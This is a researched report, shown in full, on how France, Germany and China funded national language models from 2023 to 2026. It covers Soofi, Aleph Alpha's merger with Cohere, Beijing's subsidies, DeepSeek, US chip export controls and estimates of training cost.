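In the partners' own tests, Soofi S ranked near the top in English and first in German among open models of its size, according to *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe* from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), one of the partners. This is a limited achievement because models of that size have only 3 billion active parameters, and the partners present it that way. Their technical lead, Nicolas Flores-Herr, described Soofi S as a foundation for industrial uses rather than another general chatbot. The partners planned to release it in September 2026, after tests with companies, and to publish the training code and an inventory of the data along with the weights. Few developers of open-weight models publish that much. The first release is a base model, which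 has only been pre-trained, and an instruction-following version is to come later. Fraunhofer IIS still describes larger Soofi models as future work.

Few other German developers have filled the gap. An expert commission that advises the government counted nine notable AI models from Germany between 2023 and 2025, compared with 250 from the United States. The Decoder reports that most of the nine came from research institutes, which often worked with American partners but rarely with those elsewhere in the EU. The commission also found that Germany's data centres had documented computing capacity equivalent to about 26,000 H100 chips, most of it publicly run.

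### Aleph Alpha

When German officials wanted to show in 2023 that the country could make its own models, they usually pointed to Aleph Alpha. Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, founded the company with Samuel Weinbach. At the start of the year it had about 50 specialists and had raised €28 million. The government mentioned the company's model, Luminous, when parliament asked about German alternatives to American models, and the BMBF called the company one of Germany's few commercial successes in AI.

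In November 2023, in the same week as the full Action Plan, Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than $500 million, but only about €110 million of that was equity. Most of the rest was research funding from the foundation of Dieter Schwarz, who owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and promises to buy the company's products. The equity was about the same as the €105 million Mistral had raised in June, and in December Mistral raised several times that amount.

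Sales did not make up the difference, as Aleph Alpha reported revenue of less than €1 million for 2023, according to Marchandon in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. In 2024 the company stopped competing in large general models, and Andrulis argued that a European language model was not enough to support a business. The company turned to software that helps governments and companies use AI, including other developers' models. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and left the company in 2026.

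Lack of money explains only part of this. Mistral gave its first models away, which quickly won it users and a reputation among programmers. Aleph Alpha kept Luminous proprietary and tried to sell it to public authorities and cautious industries, which are slow to buy. By the time such a customer decided, it could download a better model for free. The German government could have helped by acting as an anchor customer, but that might only have prolonged the life of a model that had fallen behind.

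Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for companies and governments, became public in April 2026. The German and Canadian governments supported it (ITPro, *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*). The two companies signed the final agreement on 16 September and value the combined business at about $20 billion. It will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, while Heidelberg will become a research centre (Soltys 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive will be Cohere's chief operating officer, and Weinbach will be its chief research officer.

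Cohere is much the larger partner in what the companies call a merger. It had $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, speaks for the combined company. Cohere (2026) has promised to invest in both countries and to build safeguards for digital sovereignty into how the company is run. The deal still needed regulatory approval in September. The companies expected to complete it before the end of the year, but it does not seem to have closed by early December.

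The merger has advantages for German authorities. Cohere designs its models to run on a customer's own computers, and a supplier based in Toronto and Berlin is less exposed to an American order like the one that stopped Anthropic's service in June 2026. But Germany loses its only well-known independent developer of general language models.

The Schwarz Group, the retail company behind Lidl, has been a more generous sponsor than the state throughout. It is putting €500 million into the merged company, which will use Schwarz's cloud service, StackIT. Marchandon reports that the group is also spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a German data centre campus for up to 100,000 AI chips. The campus would cost about thirty times as much as LEAM and could hold more than twenty times as many chips.

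### A contest and a new plan

The government is still supporting new developers through SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which is running a €125 million contest for teams that want to set up AI laboratories. The sum is six times the SOOFI grant. SPRIND usually pays several teams at first and drops the weaker ones at each stage, which suits the field better than a fixed consortium does. But even a team that won all of the money would have about 4 percent of what Mistral raised in September 2026. That would be enough to test an unusual idea, but hardly enough to train a frontier model by the usual methods.

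A broader plan followed on 2 November 2026. That summer, the government's National Security Council had set up a task force under the digital ministry to coordinate AI projects scattered across ministries. The KI Bundesverband had asked for such coordination three years earlier. The task force warned that the next 12 to 18 months would determine whether Germany could narrow the gap with the United States and China, and proposed 18 measures, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026).

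Most of its targets for 2030 concern the use of AI. By then, at least 80 percent of large companies, 55 percent of smaller ones and 90 percent of federal authorities should be using it. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026) reports that the number of AI start-ups should triple and that AI should account for more than 10 percent of economic output. Data centre capacity should quadruple from its 2025 level. Germany could meet all these targets with American models.

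The task force was more cautious about frontier models than Stark-Watzinger had been in 2023. It wanted to secure access to the world's leading models, work with France and Canada to strengthen European alternatives, and concentrate German development on specialised models for industry. These aims are more realistic for a country whose largest public model project has a budget of €20 million.

The task force also wanted the state to become an anchor customer, with contracts and pilot projects that help European suppliers enter the market. Of the 18 measures, this one could matter most to a company like Mistral or Cohere, because it brings in revenue, not just research grants. Senior officials are to meet at least every three months to check progress, according to mobiFlip's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026). But the plan has no binding budget, so every measure depends on what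 the ministries and parliament set aside for it.

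## What did China announce in 2023, and what came of it?

China's central government signalled in April 2023 that it wanted general AI, but it did not announce a programme or a budget. Beijing's municipal government made most of the concrete promises (journalists call both governments "Beijing"), and its first batch of computing subsidies came to only about 40 million yuan ($5.5 million). By late 2026 Chinese companies were publishing the strongest open-weight models in the world. Most of these companies had grown on private money, and the central government's AI fund invested in the best known, DeepSeek, only after it had become famous.

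### The central government's signal

After a meeting in late April 2023, the Politburo, a group of 24 of the most senior officials of the Communist Party, the state and the army, called for attention to general artificial intelligence, an "innovation ecosystem" around it and the prevention of risks. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first time a Politburo readout had promoted general AI. The national AI plan of 2017 had barely mentioned general AI.

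The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, so the statement does not prove that China's leaders had decided to build a machine as capable as a human. It mattered mainly because lower officials took it as a sign of what their superiors would support. In July an institute under the industry ministry recruited Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and the security company 360 to draft a national standard for large language models.

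### What the city of Beijing promised

The city's economy and information technology bureau had already published a white paper on AI in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. TechNode reported that the city would support leading companies in making a model to match ChatGPT and would build an open-source framework. City agencies were also opening more of their data, for example on taxation and urban management.

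A draft policy followed in mid-May, and the city published the final version, with 21 measures, on 30 May. Computing power came first. Jiang's *China's capital Beijing to provide state-sponsored computing resources to AI firms* connects this with the tightening American limits on chip sales to China, and the city called the need for computing urgent. It planned a "computing partnership" between Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and a municipal supercomputing centre. They would pool their machines, the city would subsidise the price, and teams training large models in Beijing would probably get priority. The city also wanted to use machines in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, which suggests that it did not have enough of its own.

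The city set up a similar partnership for training data, with nine initial members, and planned a data marketplace and a platform for crowdsourced labelling. It was particularly short of good Chinese text. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023) also promised support for research on efficient training, reasoning, agents and software for AI chips, along with public services for testing models. The last measures covered safety and supervision.

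The measures listed uses for the models in city services, medicine, finance, science, driving and urban management. In July the head of the economy bureau said the city would encourage its agencies, state-owned companies and public institutions to buy "secure and reliable" models. Beijing thus offered to be an anchor customer more than three years before the German government proposed to become one.

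The same official counted about 80 large language models in China, 40 of them from Beijing, according to The Star's *Beijing now home to half of China-developed AI models*. *Game-changer AI gets full support* (Cheng, 2023) counts 38 from Beijing, followed by Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang. Neither count measures the models' quality. No company had yet received a licence to offer a chatbot to the general public, so many of the models were available only on trial.

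Other cities were competing with Beijing for the same companies. A district official in Shanghai warned that China might fall far behind the United States if it could not make its own general model within six months.

### How a computing subsidy or voucher works

A developer without its own data centre rents chips from a cloud company, usually by the hour. With a computing subsidy, the city pays part of the bill or pays the cloud company to lower its price. A voucher has the same effect, but the city gives the developer credit that it can spend only on approved services, and the supplier collects the money from the city. In both cases the developer keeps its model and its shares, and the city does not have to judge whether the design is good.

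However, a subsidy does not increase the number of chips. If a city has too few, lower prices mostly lengthen the queue, and access depends more on the officials who set priorities than on the discount. This is probably why Beijing combined the subsidy with pooled machines.

The first batch of 40 million yuan was also very small. Split evenly, it would have provided about $140,000 for each of the city's 40 models. The whole batch was about equal to the cost DeepSeek later reported for V3's final training run.

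Beijing increased its support in 2024. Under the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), one large project could receive up to 50 million yuan, more than the total for the first batch in 2023. Teams had to compete for the money, which would cover only part of a project's cost. The city also introduced "model vouchers" to help developers find customers, whereas computing subsidies reduce the cost of making a model. The vouchers pay for using a model, adapting it in the cloud or installing it on a customer's own machines.

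### Public institutes and private developers

China did have a state-backed research institute that trained large models, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The central science ministry and the city of Beijing supported the creation of this non-profit in 2018. In June 2021, well before ChatGPT, BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. In June 2023 it published Aquila, a family of open language models, but these never became leading products. BAAI increasingly worked on tools for other developers, such as tests for comparing models and software for searching text.

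The institute may have contributed less through its models than through the researchers it trained and connected, whose companies then overtook it. Tang Jie, a professor at the public Tsinghua University, led the Wu Dao project and co-founded Zhipu, which grew out of his university laboratory. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot in 2023.

The five developers below had quite different sources of money.

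| Developer | Home city | Founded | Main sources of money up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Beijing | 2000 | Search advertising |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | 1999 | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Beijing | 2019 | Venture capital, technology companies, city funds |
| Moonshot | Beijing | 2023 | Venture capital, Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer |

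Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 and was the early favourite. It kept its best models proprietary. Alibaba began publishing the weights of its Qwen models that August. As a cloud company, it could earn money when customers ran the models on its machines.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is an engineer who studied at Zhejiang University and ran the investment fund High-Flyer. By the end of 2017, the fund used AI for nearly all its trading strategies, according to 鉅亨網's *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價*. It bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale. Liang set up DeepSeek in July 2023, two months after the city of Beijing published its measures, and in a different city.

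### From 80 models to a few

Chinese commentators called the rush of 2023 the "war of a hundred models", and most of the models soon disappeared from view. DeepSeek did much to speed this up. In May 2024 it released its V2 model, charging about one yuan to process a million tokens (fragments of text), roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks. Developers without another business to pay for training could hardly keep up. In 2025 the Beijing start-up 01.AI stopped training large models and began selling services built on DeepSeek's, while Baichuan, also from Beijing, concentrated on medicine.

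In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers and that anyone could download. R1 was as good as DeepSeek had promised and came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Investors had assumed that only companies with enormous budgets could build such a model, and technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The investors were reacting partly to a misleading number, because the low cost that DeepSeek had reported was for the final training run of V3, not for R1.

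Competitors then copied DeepSeek by publishing their models' weights. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases since 2023. All of those from 2023 came from Meta and Mistral, while nine of the ten from between January 2025 and August 2026 came from Chinese companies.

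The city's white paper and its 2024 plan also encouraged open-source models, but DeepSeek had a business reason for openness. Liang argued that a closed model gives its owner only a short advantage when the technology changes so quickly, and that a company's lasting value is in its team. Publishing good weights also wins foreign users who would hesitate to send data to a Chinese company's servers. By August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for access to models, were Chinese and had open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

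The strongest downloadable model in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points on an index for comparing models over time, against 323 for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time. Moonshot began selling access in October and published the weights on 4 November. Under the licence, companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

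Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August 2026 and that investors value the company at about $50 billion. Even successful developers remain vulnerable to competition. When DeepSeek released a cheap new model in September, shares in Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, fell.

### The American chip controls

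The United States introduced its main export controls on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge, says they restrict China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and to make its own. Companies can apply for a licence to sell restricted chips, but for several years the agency's policy was to refuse most applications.

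The first version restricted a chip only if it was very fast and also exchanged data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The agency closed this gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the agency dropped the data-exchange test and added one for computing power relative to chip size, so that buyers could not simply combine many small chips. In December 2024 the agency also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which made it harder for Huawei to produce substitutes.

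Chinese developers adapted partly through better engineering. DeepSeek reported that its V4 model, released in April 2026, needs 27 percent of the computing and 10 percent of the memory its predecessor used for each new fragment of a very long text, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). Developers also turned to Huawei's Ascend chips. V4 runs on them, and Zhipu trained its 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 entirely on them, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Zhipu's achievement is more important, because training is much harder to move to new chips than running a finished model.

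Chinese companies also rented American chips abroad. The 2023 rule stopped companies from exporting chips to other countries "for" a Chinese company, but it did not expressly mention renting out computing time. As a result, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew quickly, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

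Some developers may also have used smuggled chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. The patterns cannot show where the chips were, so developers could have rented machines in Malaysia or used smuggled chips in China. Either way, the patterns suggest that Chinese models' success is not due entirely to clever engineering on weak hardware.

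American export policy then both loosened and tightened in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip from the generation before Blackwell, case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits sales to China to half of what the seller ships to American customers and requires independent testing. By 11 May the agency had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

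Few of the H200 chips reached mainland China, because the Chinese government restricted imports to make companies buy domestic chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By then, Chinese restrictions were a bigger obstacle to H200 imports than American ones. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips that month without giving a reason.

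The United States restricted renting on 19 November 2026. The new rule measures computing in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP:

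12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

This is just over a third of the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3, and current models need far more. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The effect on Chinese developers was therefore not yet visible in early December. Tencent's president expects the rule to set back everyone in China.

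### The national AI fund and "AI Plus"

The central government set up its $8.8 billion National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in early 2025, around the time R1 came out. The fund's best-known investment was in DeepSeek, which took outside money for the first time in June 2026. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang. The other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights and for at least five years. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

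DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan more in October. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors, and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also invested, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek is still private and controlled by its founder, but the state now has a direct say in it.

"AI Plus" is the central government's policy for getting other industries to use AI. Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Germany's plan of November 2026 has similar targets. The city of Beijing's version, from July 2024, also aimed for three to five advanced and "independently controllable" foundation models by the end of 2025, along with 100 models for particular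 industries. Baidu, Zhipu and Moonshot are all based in Beijing, so the city probably reached its target number of foundation models. It is less certain that these models were independently controllable, because most developers wanted Nvidia chips.

### How much of this did the state achieve?

On one reading, Chinese developers succeeded because the state had created favorable conditions for them. Public universities educated most of their researchers, and BAAI gave some of them experience with very large models years before ChatGPT. Chinese licensing rules, together with OpenAI's decision not to serve China, kept the strongest American chatbots out of the market. Zhipu fits this reading best. It came out of a public university, and funds belonging to several cities, including Hangzhou and Zhuhai, invested in it in 2025. The state is also funding the domestic chip industry that made it possible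 for Zhipu to train GLM-5 on Huawei's machines.

The other reading is that private companies built the models and state support came late. DeepSeek is the best evidence. A hedge fund paid for its chips and staff, and the national fund invested about 17 months after the release of R1. Alibaba had its own cloud business, and Moonshot raised private capital. The city of Beijing's subsidies cannot explain why Zhipu and Moonshot did better than 01.AI and Baichuan, because all four were based there and could seek the same help. The government also hindered developers by keeping Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country.

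The second reading explains the models of 2023 to 2025 better. The 2023 announcements were too small and too general to have produced R1 or Kimi K2, and the state did not pick the winners in advance. The reading is less convincing on why China had so many capable companies. Decades of public spending on universities helped create them, as in France, and so did a large home market without OpenAI. China also had rich technology companies and investors that could pay for dozens of attempts, most of which failed, while Germany had one, Aleph Alpha.

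The two readings will be harder to separate because the central government owns shares in DeepSeek, decides which foreign chips DeepSeek's competitors may import, and supports the companies that make alternatives to those chips. Liang told investors before the June round that he would put research ahead of short-term profit and keep publishing open models. The state fund is the only outside investor from that round with a vote on whether he does.

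## Was the public money enough to build a leading model?

France, Germany and the city of Beijing each spent enough public money on language models to train a small one, but none spent close to what a leading model cost in 2026. The gap was much narrower in 2023, when the German research ministry's €1.6 billion could have paid for more than thirty final training runs at the level of that year's best models, although the money was not meant for that.

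### Why headline totals mislead

At the start of 2024 The Economist counted $40 billion to $50 billion of government money for AI in the United States, about the same in China, and about $40 billion in six other countries combined, including France and Germany. Such totals combine research grants, chip factories, training places, loans, and private investment that governments hope to attract. The American figure is close to the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022, most of which subsidises chip factories. These take years to build, and their chips may go to developers abroad. Direct American public funding for AI in 2022 was only $3.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Germany doubles funds for AI ‘made in Europe’* (2023).

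European totals also rely on money from outside the European Commission. In 2023 the Commission was investing €1 billion a year in AI research and expected companies and member states to help raise annual investment to €20 billion. Its later InvestAI initiative has a headline figure of €200 billion, but interface, a think tank, puts the dedicated fund for very large AI data centres at €20 billion.

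Published totals for Germany's AI spending vary. The Next Web reported nearly €1 billion in August 2023, and the research ministry's full plan in November gave €1.6 billion. *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), by the government's expert commission on research and innovation (EFI), gives a budget of about €5 billion for the national AI strategy from 2018 to 2025, but concrete projects had used only €2.8 billion of it by the end of 2024. It also cites an estimate of €22 billion for all AI-related spending in Germany in 2023, including spending by companies.

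The table compares the 2023 headline figures with the public money that can be traced to training language models, or to the machines and data used for training.

| Country | Headline in 2023 | Identifiable money for model training |
|---|---|---|
| France | €500 million | €45 million to enlarge the Jean Zay supercomputer; €9 million paid for open data and models by mid-2025 |
| Germany | €1.6 billion | About €20 million for SOOFI; a smaller project, OpenGPT-X, before it |
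| China | No national sum | 40 million yuan ($5.5 million) in the city of Beijing's first computing subsidies; up to 50 million yuan for a large project from 2024 |

The French figure is on the high side because scientists from many fields share Jean Zay, but it leaves out Bpifrance's undisclosed first investment in Mistral. The Chinese figure is certainly too low, because it covers one city and omits the national fund's stake in DeepSeek, though that came only in 2026. None of the German money in the last column came from the €1.6 billion.

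### What a training run costs

The rule of thumb behind the earlier estimate for Soofi S is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic of training. To make a prediction, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. For Soofi S, this gives:

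6 × 3 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The next step is to convert operations into chip-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the rated speed of an H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing.) Most training uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed, and chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. About 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption:

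4.9 × 10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 340,000 chip-hours

Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed deals in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, the final run for Soofi S would cost about $0.9 million.

The next table repeats the calculation for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last two columns are calculated as if every documented chip in a country were used only for that run. EFI counted about 26,000 H100 equivalents in Germany in 2025, and The Decoder gives about 1.4 million for the United States from the same data.

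| | Soofi S | 10²⁵ FLOP | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 340,000 | 6.9 million | 350 million |
| Rental cost at $2.74 an hour | $0.9 million | $19 million | $950 million |
| Time on German capacity | 13 hours | 11 days | 18 months |
| Time on American capacity | 15 minutes | 5 hours | 10 days |

Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computing as Soofi S. Grok 4's estimated cost is roughly ten times all the identifiable training money in the three countries. Developers have probably used even more computing since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but many companies no longer publish their figures.

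The middle column shows what governments could have bought in 2023. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of that size was close to the frontier then. Chips were more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average of $6.62 an hour for an H100 in the second half of 2023, so the run would have cost about $46 million. The LEAM data centre that the German government rejected could also have handled the run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 32 times as large as GPT-3's, so going by its planners' estimate, the machine would have needed seven to eleven months. The model would have been well behind the frontier by then, but far larger than anything Germany has trained since.

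Beijing's first subsidies could also have paid for a serious model if the city had given them all to one developer. Shanghai Metals Market, which tracks computing rents as well as metals, reported an offer of about 14.58 yuan per H100-hour (*H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*). At that price, the 40 million yuan would buy 2.7 million hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek reported for V3, though it would have bought far fewer at 2023 prices.

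### How reliable is the estimate?

The rule works fairly well for DeepSeek-V3. It predicts about 2.3 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million.

The estimate is less accurate for Soofi S. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, give slightly more precise inputs, 3.2 billion active parameters and 26.7 trillion tokens, which raise the training compute by only 5 percent. But the team used about 253,000 hours on Nvidia B200s, which are more than twice as fast as H100s on paper. That is equivalent to about 570,000 H100-hours, some 70 percent more than the estimate. One likely reason is the model's design, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data.

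The rental price is just as uncertain. SemiAnalysis gives $3.68 an hour for a B200 in April 2026, in the middle of the Soofi run, so the hours the team used would have cost $0.9 million. By 28 November the price was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which would raise the total to $2.4 million. The two indexes use different methods, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also reports a steep rise, of 120 percent for the B200 since January. Even at the November price, the run would have cost only about a tenth of SOOFI's grant.

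$950 million is probably too low for a run as large as Grok 4's. Finishing it in three months would take about 160,000 H100s on one fast network, and renting that many together costs more per chip than renting a few spare ones. Musk, who was looking for chips to rent and so had reason to follow the market, said in December 2026 that rents were rising for large, well-connected blocks of chips and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

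The capacity figures are even rougher. EFI warns that they cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large computing centres and that readers should use them only to compare countries. The American figure is also out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped processors for Google equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Germany's figure of 26,000 H100 equivalents is also too low for 2026. EFI puts the public supercomputer JUPITER alone at about 24,000, and Deutsche Telekom's new data centre in Munich adds about 20,000. The Munich centre could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. The SOOFI team used at most 512 of the centre's 10,000 chips, so by 2026 a lack of suitable machines in Germany no longer explained why Soofi S was small.

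### What the formula leaves out

Like the cost that DeepSeek reported for V3, the formula covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have cost only about a tenth of the 2025 sum. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre of the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. A company with such a data centre can compare designs at a scale where a publicly funded team might get only one attempt.

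The formula also leaves out post-training and staff, although staff are one of the largest development costs. It treats the training text as free, although EFI reports that many experts consider a lack of data a bigger obstacle in Europe than a lack of computing power. Doubts about EU data protection law delayed some German research models by several months, and their makers then released them for research use only.

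Serving users can take more computing power than training a model. In a report for Germany's digital ministry, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer estimate that by the end of 2028 the country will need 850,000 H100 equivalents to use AI in some parts of the economy and administration, and 3.4 million to use it in all parts. The lower figure is more than 30 times the capacity that EFI documented for 2025.

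Even well-funded developers in China cannot always buy the chips they need. China will have up to 3.5 million AI chips available in 2026, while demand is well over 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A rack of Nvidia B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million there. At such prices, part of a computing subsidy goes to the markup caused by the shortage.

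Leading companies can pay for all of this because their budgets are much larger. An Epoch AI estimate, reproduced in Awesome Capital (2026), puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing alone. At that rate, SOOFI's whole grant would last Anthropic about five hours, and Germany's €1.6 billion between two and three weeks. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion, nearly the total The Economist counted for six governments.

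### Why companies cannot simply use public supercomputers

Europe has spent far more on public computing than on language models. EU and national funding for supercomputers and the "AI factories" around them totals about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to The Next Web (2026). But commercial developers can make only limited use of these machines.

EU state-aid law generally forbids governments from giving selected companies an advantage that distorts competition between member states. Cheap time on a public supercomputer can be such an advantage, so companies may use these machines only for early-stage work. A company could test a new training method on JUPITER, but not train the model it plans to sell. This restricts Germany more than the United States, because public bodies run most of Germany's AI computing capacity, while private companies own most of America's.

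The rule has a good purpose, since without it the richest member states could outbid the others in subsidising their own companies. EFI still wants the EU to find a way for companies to use the public machines commercially.

The Commission's plan for five "gigafactories" would partly avoid the problem by bringing in private owners. Each would have about 100,000 H100 equivalents and cost €3 billion to €5 billion. The EU would pay up to 17 percent of the investment, and the member states involved would pay at least as much as the EU, in return for a share of the computing time for public purposes. One gigafactory could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. EFI doubts there will be enough suitable customers, because Europe has no equivalent of OpenAI or Anthropic to use the capacity, and the chips last only three to five years.

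### Could a cheaper model be enough?

Some people argue that governments do not need such sums, because training methods keep improving and smaller, specialised models can handle many of the tasks. Soofi S is good evidence for this view. In the team's own tests, it matched models with 14 to 27 billion active parameters in English and German, and it beat the much larger Swiss model Apertus. Apertus took far more chip-hours to train, although it covers many more languages and was trained on older chips. Soofi S is also cheaper to run on long texts, where it produces eight to nine times as much output per chip as the models it matched. For a German manufacturer that wants to search technical documents on its own computers, this efficiency may matter more than a higher score on a general test.

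More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, perhaps because other companies had found better training methods.

But finding those methods is expensive. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more to develop GPT-5 overall, because it ran so many experiments. Soofi S benefited from similar spending elsewhere. Its team used Nvidia's design and some synthetic training data, which other models usually write. A small public project can build on work that richer developers publish, but will struggle to overtake them this way.

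Richer developers can also use any low-cost method that a small team can, and apply it to a larger model. So far they have spent the money this saves on more computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that costs are falling quickly while total spending rises, and that the largest cloud companies are expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026.

A government that wants a useful model in its own language therefore has good reason to build a smaller one, and France and Germany could each afford several. But the case for smaller models is weak if the goal is to build one of the best models in the world. Even DeepSeek, whose V3 training run did more than any other to popularise the idea of cheap training, raised about 150 billion yuan in 2026.

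## Why did the three governments want models of their own?

In 2023 German officials worried mainly that American companies would take business from German ones. French officials had concluded after ChatGPT's release that their country depended almost completely on foreign technology. The fear that Washington might cut off access became prominent in both countries only later, and in June 2026 Washington did cut it off for just under three weeks. Chinese officials had reason to fear this from the start, and they also wanted control over the content models produce.

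### What German officials said in private

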